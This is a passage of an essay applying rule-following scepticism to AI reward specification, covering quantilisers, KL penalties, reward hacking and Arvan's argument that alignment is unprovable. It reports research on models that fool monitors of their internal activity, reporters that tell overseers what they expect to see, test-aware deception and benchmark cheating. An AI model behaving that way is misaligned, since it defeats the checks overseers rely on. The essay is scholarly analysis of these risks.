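In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a case where a preference for simplicity could favour the deviant reading. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible action. Developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer.

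At least two functions fit this training:

- **The direct translator** finds out what the predictor represents about the diamond and reports it.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers as long as people aren't fooled. If a thief puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

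The simulator may well be shorter than the translator. It is not a patched version of the translator, so it has no obvious reason to be longer. The translator has to connect the predictor's way of representing the world, which may be nothing like ours, with human concepts such as "diamond", and this connection could become more complicated as the predictor improves. The simulator needs only the camera images and a model of how people reason about them, and a good predictor may already contain both. Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies, including rewarding reporters for being simple or quick to compute. For each one, they described a possible situation in which training would still produce the simulator.

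Christiano and colleagues don't discuss Lewis, but their simulator poses the same problem as Williams's arithmetical interpretation, since it is natural on its own terms. The problem also resembles an objection to the balance of use and naturalness that Hawthorne developed from a case of Williams's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Some distant planet might match our beliefs about Earth better than Earth does. On that theory, our words would then refer to that planet, because this reading makes more of what we say true and is no less natural. Similarly, the simulator fits the training answers better than the translator whenever people made mistakes in those answers. A theory that adds fit to naturalness could therefore favour the simulator on both counts. Lewis's full theory can reject the distant planet because nobody has detailed beliefs about it, but the simulator is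 harder to dismiss because it concerns the people who wrote the answers.

Experiments give some hope that the translator can be found. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity for prompts without Bob recovered 89 per cent of the resulting loss in performance, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on. But people knew all the correct answers in this experiment, and the models had been built to represent the truth before they were trained to answer wrongly.

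Some researchers had hoped to find a model's beliefs without labels by looking for an internal feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. In 2023, however, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can pass this test as well as truth does. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each film review, the method often detected which word they had added instead of whether the review was positive. The network's most prominent feature was a natural one to find, but it wasn't the one the researchers wanted.

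### Goals with exceptions

Human goals may also be gerrymandered. Designers might want an assistant that is brief except about medicines, and frank except with the recently bereaved. Each concept in that goal could be natural even though the combination is not. Schwarz illustrates the problem with letting naturalness override such choices. Suppose he introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If words tend to refer to natural properties, "poiu" might mean only the members of the administration without anyone knowing it. Schwarz finds such secret meanings absurd, and designers who had written an exception into their goal would surely agree.

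Naturalness is more plausibly a default that people's verdicts can overturn. Suppose that a learner initially favours shorter descriptions, halving a reading's probability for each extra bit, and that B takes 20 bits more than A to describe. A then begins about a million times as probable as B. Labels on answers with up to ten details leave these odds unchanged. But if raters who follow B prefer ten details to 20 with 90 per cent reliability, each such verdict makes B nine times as probable relative to A, and seven in a row put B ahead. A few verdicts can therefore correct a wrong default when people can recognise the disputed cases. With the vault, asking more questions would make things worse, because raters who see a diamond on the screen will say that it is there, and each such answer favours the simulator.

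Naturalness can settle cases that dispositions and communal agreement leave open. The designers' dispositions might fit reading C as well as B. On reading C, the reward stays level from 10 to 15 details before falling. B has the shorter formula in the vocabulary of details, so Lewis's rule favours B and would make an answer with 12 details worse than one with 10. This verdict would surprise the designers, who had no view about 12 details and never took the length of a formula to be a reason for one.

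Developers who want to use the reply also need a way to measure naturalness. In practice, the available measure is how easily a network learns a property, which depends on the network's design and data. Training then favours properties that are simple for the network, and these will usually be simple for us too only if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right.

No optimiser can make grue more natural than green, so Lewis's standard is even safer from manipulation than facts about water or patients. The network's version of a concept lacks this protection. Developers could try to reward a system according to an internal feature that seems to represent "harmless", but optimisation would then search for harmful outputs that still activate the feature. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues ran this kind of search, looking for inputs that made language models comply with harmful requests while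 a monitor classified the models' internal activity as harmless. The monitor's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the attacks still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time.

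## Does staying close to familiar cases keep the reward's meaning settled?

Philosophers have appealed to dispositions, communal agreement, the outside world and naturalness to settle what a word means in unfamiliar cases. Developers can instead keep the optimiser away from those cases. Readings A and B agree on answers with up to ten details. An optimiser that never writes an eleventh detail can't exploit the difference between them, so nobody has to find out which one the designers meant.

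A strict ban on unfamiliar outputs would leave a language model almost nothing to write, because nearly every long answer is a string nobody has judged. Researchers therefore treat familiarity as a matter of probability. They start from a base distribution, which may describe what people do or what an unoptimised model writes, and limit how far optimisation can move a system away from it.

### Picking at random from the top

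Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser in a 2016 workshop paper. It ranks the outputs in a base distribution by their score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it only imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantiliser based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

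Sampling from the top tenth makes each output there ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest. In general, no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that:

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base

Developers don't need to know what the cost is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A strategy can meet the guarantee for every possible cost only if it never makes any output more than 1/q times as likely, and it maximises the expected score within that limit by raising the probability of the highest-scoring outputs by the full factor of 1/q.

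Suppose the designers mean B but the reward model has learned A. The base distribution spreads 99 per cent of its probability evenly over answers with 0 to 10 details, and the other 1 per cent evenly over answers with 11 to 100.

| Method | Answers with more than ten details | Average under A | Average under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1% | 5.505 | 4.595 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.28 | 3.6% | 10.66 | 7.41 |
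| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 10% | 14.55 | 5.45 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 100% | 55.5 | −35.5 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100 | −80 |

The guarantee here limits the average gap between A and B, which is 0.91 points under the base and 9.1 points with q = 0.1, the most that the guarantee allows. Mild selection helps because it replaces answers that have few details with answers that have eight to ten. The best value of q is 0.28, and below about 0.08 the quantiliser does worse than the base. Developers couldn't calculate these values without knowing how B rates long answers.

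LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But best-of-n sampling, which developers use, has a similar guarantee. It makes no output more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so it multiplies any expected harm by at most n.

### When the bound fails to help

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides what designers want into an explicit reward, which the system receives, and an implicit reward, which they left out. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages at least −k over the base distribution, the quantiliser's average true reward is at least its average explicit reward minus k/q. In the example, this lower bound is 14.55 − 9.1 = 5.45.

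The guarantee weakens if the implicit reward can also be positive. Suppose the base contains two equally likely answers, with implicit rewards of +100 and −100. The average is zero, so the base looks harmless. If the −100 answer has the higher explicit reward, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 always picks it and loses 100 points. Carey proves that if the implicit reward has no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee.

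Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base. In one task, the system had to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but the explicit reward was for leaning forwards. A system trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers outperformed the maximiser on all three tasks. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. On a pinball game, the one task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey notes that the quantilisers had only a sample of demonstrations and could only approximate the intended choice among them.

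MIRI reports two other limits that Taylor identified. Quantilisers do badly if ordinary actions often have very high or very low value, since sampling from the base can then do serious harm by itself. They also do badly in repeated games. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that makes ten separate choices can make one particular sequence ten billion times as likely as under the base. A system that chose each word of a message this way could write something harmful using only ordinary words.

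Repeated training raises a similar problem, because developers may use an optimised system as the base for their next round of optimisation. In the example, 10 per cent of answers have more than ten details after the first round, and a second round with q = 0.1 keeps only those. The average under B falls from 5.45 to −35.5, the same average as a single round with q = 0.01 would give.

### Penalising distance from the base

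Developers more often subtract a penalty for KL divergence. Write π for the optimised distribution, π₀ for the base and λ for the strength of the penalty. Training then aims to maximise:

E_π[r] − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

The solution is the same reweighting as in the earlier example with the spurious score:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/λ) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into λ log Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*), which is highest when π equals π\*.

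The multiplier has no fixed limit, whereas the quantiliser's is capped at 1/q. With λ = 50, an answer with ten details becomes 1.2 times as likely relative to an empty one, and an answer with 100 details becomes 7.4 times as likely. The average under B drops from 4.595 to 3.56. With λ = 20 it drops to −8.3, because about a fifth of answers now have more than ten details. No strength of penalty improves on the base in this example, because any pressure towards ten details also pushes towards 100.

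This cannot be detected from the size of the KL divergence from the base, which is 0.58 nats with λ = 20 but 2.3 nats for the quantiliser with q = 0.1, even though the quantiliser does better. The example is unfavourable to the penalty because the learned score of the worst answers is ten times that of the best familiar ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* accepts that KL penalties can produce good language models from a flawed reward if the reference model is already good enough.

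In 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful than it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier studied how the tails of the error affect selection without such a penalty.

A policy can have a large average error while staying close to the base policy if the error has a heavy tail. Suppose one output in t³ has an error of at least t, so that one in a trillion has an error of at least 10,000. A policy that follows the base policy 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks from those rare outputs, has an average error of at least 100. Its KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.01 × ln(10¹²), or 0.28 nats. If the error instead followed an exponential distribution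 with an average of 1, raising the average to 100 would take at least 94 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They proved that a weak enough KL penalty allows large real gains when the error is light-tailed and independent of what people want. Deviant readings don't satisfy the independence condition, as A and B showed earlier.

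### A base that is itself a guess

A language model's base distribution is usually a prediction of what people would write, learned from a finite record. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in 2024 that this makes a KL penalty unreliable for a sufficiently capable optimiser. A good predictor gives some probability to many hypotheses about how a trusted person would behave, especially in situations where it has never seen that person act. The optimiser can steer towards those situations and follow whichever hypothesis earns the most reward.

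Permanently adopting a new behaviour may add very little to the KL divergence from the predictor. If the predictor assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the trusted person would behave that way from now on, the increase is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The total stays within this limit however many steps the system takes, because the predictor becomes more confident in the hypothesis each time the behaviour fits it. Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, though they fine-tuned a language model and took the results as evidence that it is plausible. They suggest allowing only actions that the system is sure the trusted person might take, so that it asks for help when it is unsure.

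Their argument is about prediction, but it raises the sceptic's problem again, this time for the predictor. Someone who has watched a woman add small numbers can't rule out quus from her answers alone, and a cautious predictor would give it some probability. If quus earns the optimiser more reward, a penalty for straying from the predictor won't stop it from adopting quus as soon as a large sum comes up. The predictor was supposed to keep the system within familiar behaviour, but it also extends finite data to new cases.

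### Correlated proxies and the worst compatible reward

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a different penalty in 2025. They start from a reference policy, which serves as the base distribution. They call a proxy r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a correlation of r, above zero, over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy yields a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. Two r-correlated rewards can still differ without limit in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

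Their method penalises the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the average of (L − 1)² over the base, where L is the factor by which an output's probability changes, so it grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare output becomes common. In the calculation with heavy tails, the policy with a KL divergence of at most 0.28 nats has a chi-squared divergence of around 100 million. The penalty is justified because the average error can rise by at most the square root of the divergence times the error's standard deviation under the base, provided that standard deviation is finite.

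Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that the correlation allows. Scale both rewards so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If g is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² is its divergence from the reference policy, the gain in true reward satisfies:

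gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The first term is the part of the proxy's improvement that the correlation guarantees. The second is the most that the rest of the change in behaviour could lower the true reward, if the uncorrelated part of that reward opposed the change as strongly as possible. A policy with g = 1 has a guaranteed gain only if χ² is below 1.19 when r is 0.4, or below 5.26 when r is 0.9.

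Liu and colleagues compared this method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues on five tasks. The figures below are scaled so that the reference policy scores zero. The last two columns give each policy's score under the worst reward compatible with the chosen correlation.

| Task | True reward, chi-squared penalty | True reward, worst-case method | Worst case, chi-squared penalty | Worst case, worst-case method |
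|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The worst-case method gave better protection on every task, but its true reward was lower on three of the five. That comparison favours the older method, because its settings were chosen using the true reward. Even so, the older method did worse than the reference policy on the pandemic task, which counts as reward hacking by that method's own definition. The worst-case scores exclude situations that the reference policy never visits, where the reward could be arbitrarily low. All the scores are negative, so neither method guaranteed the improvements that the policies achieved.

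The worst-case method also depends on the value of r that developers choose. On the tomato task, before scaling, the reference policy scored 5.96. The trained policy scored between 6.65 and 8.24 when r was set from 0.2 to 0.6, but about 1 or less for every other value tried. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r when it is unknown and suggest estimating it from cases where people can supply the true reward.

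Readings A and B show that this estimate can be unreliable. If answers with more than ten details have a total probability of 0.1 per cent under the base, the correlation between A and B is 0.57. At 1 per cent, as in the example, it is −0.46, so A no longer counts as a correlated proxy. In the 0.1 per cent case, a random sample of 500 answers has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of the long answers. If it contains none, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, and the developers would conclude that they needed no penalty.

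### Is a probable answer a familiar one?

A distance between probability distributions depends on how often outputs occur, not on whether people have settled how to judge them. A language model may give similar probabilities to "this drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is not safe in pregnancy". Moving all the probability from the true sentence to the false one then adds less than a nat to the KL divergence, but it could be the worst change the system makes. Conversely, a correct proof in unusual notation may be very improbable even though mathematicians would readily accept it.

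The base can also contain the deviant cases. Suppose a share p of its outputs are bad but score above everything else. A quantiliser that samples from the top share q of the base's outputs will produce bad ones with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. If people check 1,000 random outputs from the base and find nothing wrong, the true share of bad outputs could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With q = 0.01, bad outputs could then make up 30 per cent of what the quantiliser produces. People would find a problem of that size by checking the quantiliser's outputs, as long as they could recognise the bad ones.

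The sceptic can also question the word "familiar". Nobody has judged most of the eight-detail answers a model might write. Developers count them as familiar because they resemble answers that people have judged, but past judgements are consistent with more than one standard of resemblance. If developers instead count an answer as familiar when the model assigns it a high probability, they avoid choosing a standard openly, but the model's training still determines one.

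### What confinement gives up

Developers often use optimisation to find solutions that people would not. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under its model of human play. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that used this model as its base distribution would have played the move at most 1 per cent of the time.

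Staying close to familiar cases was unnecessary in Go, because the rules determine who has won however strange the moves are. It is more appealing when people can't be sure how to judge an unusual result, but it would then exclude some good solutions. If the designers had meant A, the quantiliser with q = 0.1 would average 14.55 points out of a possible 100.

The same loss can be a benefit. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal disease. If this plan has a very low probability under the base distribution, a quantiliser is unlikely to choose it, even though it scores highly on the flawed goal. But an unprecedented cure may have an equally low probability, and the base probabilities alone don't distinguish the cure from the harmful plan.

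### Can developers leave the sceptic unanswered?

Someone who accepts these drawbacks can reply that developers don't need to settle what the reward means. They only need a limit on what they could lose, and Taylor's bound applies to every non-negative cost. Under reading C, which holds the reward constant from 10 to 15 details and then lowers it, the quantiliser with q = 0.1 averages 5.94 points, compared with 4.64 for the base. It also improves on the base under B. Developers could therefore use it even if no fact decides between B and C.

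The sceptic could propose another reading, which matches every judgement people have made but subtracts a million points from any answer they haven't judged, including ordinary ones. The expected penalty for the base is then enormous, so a limit of ten times that amount is useless. To get a useful limit, developers have to assume that ordinary answers are roughly as good as people think they are, and the sceptic denies that any fact makes this so.

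However, the bound is relative to the base, and it holds on the sceptic's reading too. Anyone who doubts that ordinary answers are acceptable has as much reason to distrust the unoptimised model, or the people it imitates. Anyone already willing to rely on the base can say how much more they risk by optimising. This argument resembles Kripke's sceptical solution, which also does without a fact that fixes every case. It works best when the expected cost of the base is small and q is not. If the base includes a tiny chance of catastrophe, multiplying that chance by 100 may be unacceptable on any reading.

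The reply also changes the purpose of confinement. If nothing settles whether 12 details are worse than ten, a system that stays at ten is leaving the decision to people, not avoiding a mistake. People can judge some answers with 12 details and add the ones they accept to the base. The range of permitted outputs would then grow only as fast as people could judge new cases, which is much more slowly than an optimiser can produce them.

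## Does rule-following scepticism add anything to the Goodhart analysis?

Developers can limit optimisation, check its results and correct the reward without using Kripke's sceptical argument. Someone could therefore argue that Goodhart's law already explains what goes wrong, and that engineers can ignore the sceptic.

### The case for leaving the sceptic out

A Goodhart model starts with a true objective and a proxy that differs from it. Using only these, researchers have worked out when selection does harm, forecast how quality falls as pressure rises, and designed penalties that reduce the damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly divides the alignment problem into cases where developers fail to specify what they want and cases where a system learns something else despite a correct specification. Deviant readings fit this division. If the designers meant B and the system pursues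 A, either they wrote a reward that follows A, which is a specification error, or their reward followed B and the system generalised wrongly.

The sceptic's doubt applies equally to every human instruction. "Bring me a coffee" has as many deviant readings as "be helpful", yet people still follow it as intended. The doubt also predicts nothing, since it is just as strong for a reward model that never fails as for one that fails at once. It doesn't favour any remedy either, because the instructions for carrying out a remedy have deviant readings too.

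Anyone who rejects this argument has to name something that the Goodhart analysis misses. There are three candidates:

- The true objective may be undefined at the cases that matter.
- Any further instruction about how to interpret the reward is itself finite and open to deviant readings.
- Where a case is unsettled, the remedy is to decide it, not to measure more accurately.

### An objective with gaps

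Suppose again that facts about the designers rule out A but leave B and C open. Quality falls after 10 details under B, but under C it stays level until 15 and then falls. An optimiser that follows A gradually raises the number of details from 10 to 20. At 12 details, overoptimisation has begun under B but not under C, so there is no fact about whether it has begun. An experiment with a gold model would hide this indeterminacy, because the gold model gives every answer a definite score.

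A defender of the Goodhart analysis can reply that utility models already tolerate some non-uniqueness. As Neth explains, decision theorists normally treat a utility function u as unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which replaces it with:

v = a·u + b, where a is above zero

This is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes the numbers but not which of two things is hotter. Neth's conditions for proxy failure require even less, only a ranking of states or the set of best states.

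This doesn't cover the sceptic's kind of non-uniqueness, because rescaling never changes which of two cases is better. B makes 12 details worse than 10, while C makes them equally good. If a rescaled function matches the original on any two cases with different scores, then a must be 1 and b must be 0, so it matches the original everywhere. A and B agree on eleven cases, all with different scores, and still diverge elsewhere, so neither is a rescaling of the other.

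A Goodhart model can, however, accommodate limited disagreement about what is better. In Neth's example, people value happiness x and beauty y, and the proxy is happiness alone. Suppose nothing settles exactly how much beauty counts, so true utility is x + wy, where the weight w is unsettled. Optimising the proxy takes the world from (3, 3), with a utility of 3 + 3w, to about (4.25, 0), with a utility of about 4.25. This is a loss if w is above about 0.42. If the designers' attitudes settle only that w lies between 0.5 and 2, optimising the proxy is harmful for every weight in that range.

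This method requires a limit on the candidate functions. The sceptic allows every function that fits past judgements, including some that assign very high value to unfamiliar states without beauty, so no verdict about unfamiliar states would hold under all of them. The possibility of an undefined objective therefore adds something to the usual models only when facts about the designers have already excluded most of the candidates.

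### Instructions about instructions

If a reward doesn't settle a case, developers can write down how to interpret it. They might tell a grader not to reward padding, then explain that padding means details the user doesn't need, then have to explain "need". *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* traces this difficulty to Wittgenstein's remark that any interpretation can itself be interpreted in different ways. If following a rule only meant interpreting it, any action could be made to agree with the rule.

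Recent work on alignment reaches a milder conclusion without relying on the sceptic's argument. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles need interpretation before they yield verdicts on particular cases. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that ambiguity can enter both when people write a rule and when someone applies it. For example, "Be respectful" is vague as written, while "Use at most 100 words" seems precise but becomes ambiguous when applied to an answer that contains a table of figures. The paper finds that both kinds of ambiguity pass into the training signal in constitutional AI, where a language model judges outputs by written principles.

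In the Goodhart analysis, each new instruction can count as a better proxy. This is often accurate. In ImpossibleBench, for example, stricter wording made GPT-5 cheat far less. The regress of interpretations is compatible with such instructions working, but it implies that an added instruction can't by itself explain why the model follows it as intended. Part of the explanation must lie in how the model was trained and which continuations come easily to it, just as Wittgenstein pointed to custom and training in people.

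A learner might avoid the regress by revising its view as cases come in. It could start by assuming that every answer of some kind is acceptable, and drop the assumption at the first counterexample. If the assumption has a definite meaning, the learner has to drop it at most once. Barman and colleagues reply that this takes for granted that the words keep the same meaning as the range of cases grows, which the sceptic disputes. The learner also never finds out that a true generalisation is true, because it can't rule out a counterexample in the next case.

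### Deciding instead of measuring

Suppose 1,000 raters judge whether an answer with 12 details is worse than one with 10, and 52 per cent say it is. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 raters it would shrink to about 0.3 points, and developers would know very precisely how the population divides. But if the designers never settled the matter, developers can't learn from this what the designers meant. Someone still has to decide whether to follow the majority, let each user choose, or treat the two answers as equal.

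Measured agreement can also hide the fact that nobody has chosen between two criteria. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a user and a model may both say "fairness" while applying different criteria. If the model adopts the user's wording under pressure, the exchange looks like agreement. The paper recommends that a model give its reason whenever it revises its view, which makes a mismatch visible. Someone still has to choose between the criteria, as the lender had to choose between two measures of fairness.

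The difference between measuring and deciding therefore affects what developers should do next. It also creates a risk that a company will excuse a plain mistake by claiming that the case had been open. If its system deceived customers, for example, the company could "decide" that the deception counts as persuasion. Developers need evidence that a case was open before they decide it themselves.

But this remedy works only if we reject the sceptic's full conclusion. A decision is one more finite instruction, so if no instruction ever settles a new case, decisions don't either. The same problem applies to gaps in the objective, which we can notice only by contrast with settled cases. The most useful additions to the Goodhart analysis come from the ordinary incompleteness of what people mean, which lawyers and philosophers of vagueness also study. Kripke's argument gives developers a reason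 to look for that incompleteness, but its full conclusion would make every case equally unsettled.

### Arvan's argument that alignment is impossible

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from Kripke and Goodman. He argued in *AI & Society* in 2024 that nobody can reliably align a language model with human values, because finite testing can never show which goal it has learned. He made the same argument in *Scientific American* in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025).

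His example compares two functions. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the data from before that date fit both functions. The date has passed without any such event, but the example works equally well with a later date.

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Researchers learn what a model is doing by observing its outputs and internal activity in a finite number of situations.
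2. For every aligned function that fits these observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit them equally well.
3. If two functions fit the observations equally well, the observations give no reason to think that the model has learned one and not the other.
4. So researchers can never reliably show that a model is aligned.
5. Since misaligned functions far outnumber aligned ones, misalignment is always far more probable.

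One objection is that this argument proves too much, because it applies to people as well. An accountant who has been honest for ten years has behaved exactly like someone who will be honest only until she controls the company's money. Arvan accepts much of the parallel. He thinks societies keep people in line through police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad, and that AI requires the same treatment.

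His reply makes the argument consistent, but the remedy faces the problem it was meant to solve. "Responds to deterrence" and "responds to deterrence until 2030" fit the same record. If past observations give no reason to expect one over the other, nobody has grounds to rely on police. If they do give a reason, then tests of a language model can also provide some evidence about what it will do. That evidence may well be weaker than our evidence about people, since a model resembles us much less than other people do, but this is an ordinary empirical difference.

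Another objection is that a lack of proof doesn't imply a lack of evidence. A proof has to exclude every alternative, but evidence only has to make some of them less likely. Observations that two functions both predict don't change the odds between them, but those odds need not start equal. Suppose that training is 2²¹ times less likely to produce the version that switches on a given date than the plain function, 2²² times less likely to produce the version that switches on the next date, and so on for ever. The switching versions together are then about a million times less likely than the plain function, even though there are infinitely many of them.

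Researchers can base those starting odds on more than the test results, because they also know the data, the design of the network and the training method. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, an essay about a different argument for AI risk, describes the error of reasoning from a less informative description than the one we have. For example, a conclusion about a man called Bob may look reasonable until we remember that he is a vet. Judging a model only as "something that passed these tests" similarly ignores how it came to pass them.

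Researchers can also use their knowledge of how models work to test for some deviant functions in advance. A language model with fixed parameters can respond to the date only if something in its input indicates the date, so researchers can put false dates in its prompts. The model might detect that the dates are false, and Arvan stresses that simulated control of critical infrastructure differs from real control. The test is therefore inconclusive, but it can still change the probabilities assigned to deviant functions.

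Arvan denies that looking inside the network helps. Although Anthropic has isolated millions of concepts in one of its models, he argues that the model may always learn a misaligned concept later. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) treats understanding as a matter of degree. It cites discoveries like Anthropic's as evidence against the extreme view that networks are impossible to interpret, but concedes that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. This worry is more modest than Arvan's and doesn't depend on counting functions.

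Some deviant functions are also much more likely than an arbitrary date switch. For example, "behave well whenever this looks like a test" is short and useful to a system with almost any hidden goal. Arvan argues that concealment is the best strategy for a misaligned model, and that models already recognise tests and deceive. These observations are a better reason for concern than his proof, because they are evidence about which functions training is likely to produce.

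Even if the proof were sound, it would not show that the Goodhart models lack a true objective. Arvan treats "tell humans the truth" as a definite goal and asks whether anyone can know that a model has learned it. Kripke asked whether any fact makes the words mean that goal.

### Models that stop adding correctly

Barman and colleagues seem to have tested Kripke's own example experimentally. They trained language models on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length, then tested the models on longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

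| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, added number information | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, added number information | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
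| Qwen3-0.6B, digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, added number information | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Two smaller models trained on ordinary text, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, reached only 30 and 36 per cent accuracy even on the familiar lengths.

Random errors adding up over more columns can't explain the sharpest drops in accuracy. If Llama-3.2-1B made such errors at a constant rate per column and scored 94 per cent on 15-digit numbers, it would score about the same on 17-digit numbers. Its behaviour changes at the edge of the training data, much as quus departs from addition at 57. Marking each digit's position helped Qwen3-0.6B considerably, even though the marks don't explain how to carry, so part of the difficulty may have been lining up the columns.

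In another experiment, the researchers gave models a step-by-step rule for addition in the prompt. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 per cent on five-digit numbers to 39 per cent on 35-digit ones. This decline is gentler, and a constant success rate of 97.3 per cent per column would produce nearly the same results. But the model mostly did not use the rule. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it gave the right answer, 96,460, after writing out steps that would have led to 100,000.

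The model appears to have executed the rule badly. Across all lengths, it removed digits correctly in more than 99.9 per cent of steps but got the carry right only about half the time, roughly what it would have scored by always writing the same carry. A sceptic might say that the instruction failed because it needed interpreting, but bad execution is a simpler explanation, and nothing indicates that the model was following a coherent alternative rule.

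Barman and colleagues write that models which learn only the patterns of their training data will collapse on longer numbers "as the plus/quus problem predicts". Kripke's argument doesn't imply this, because it applies equally to someone who gets every sum right. Since perfect scores would not have weakened the sceptic's case, the collapse doesn't support it.

The scoring also assumes that "+" still requires the sum for longer numbers, which the sceptic denies. Barman and colleagues chose arithmetic because its correct extension is specified independently of the models. They acknowledge that longer numbers test a model's ability both to represent the numerals and to apply the procedure, and that their measurements don't fully separate the two. The collapse is therefore evidence of a failure to generalise, but not about whether meaning is determinate.

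It does bear on the engineer's hope that training will avoid deviant functions. These networks learned functions that largely matched addition on familiar lengths and departed from it on numbers a digit or two longer, without anyone designing an exception. A reward model could fail in the same way at the edge of its data. Researchers can calculate the right answer to an addition problem and measure the model's error. But if a reward model's scores changed abruptly between 10 and 12 details, and nothing settled whether the designers meant B or C, there would be no single correct score to compare them with.
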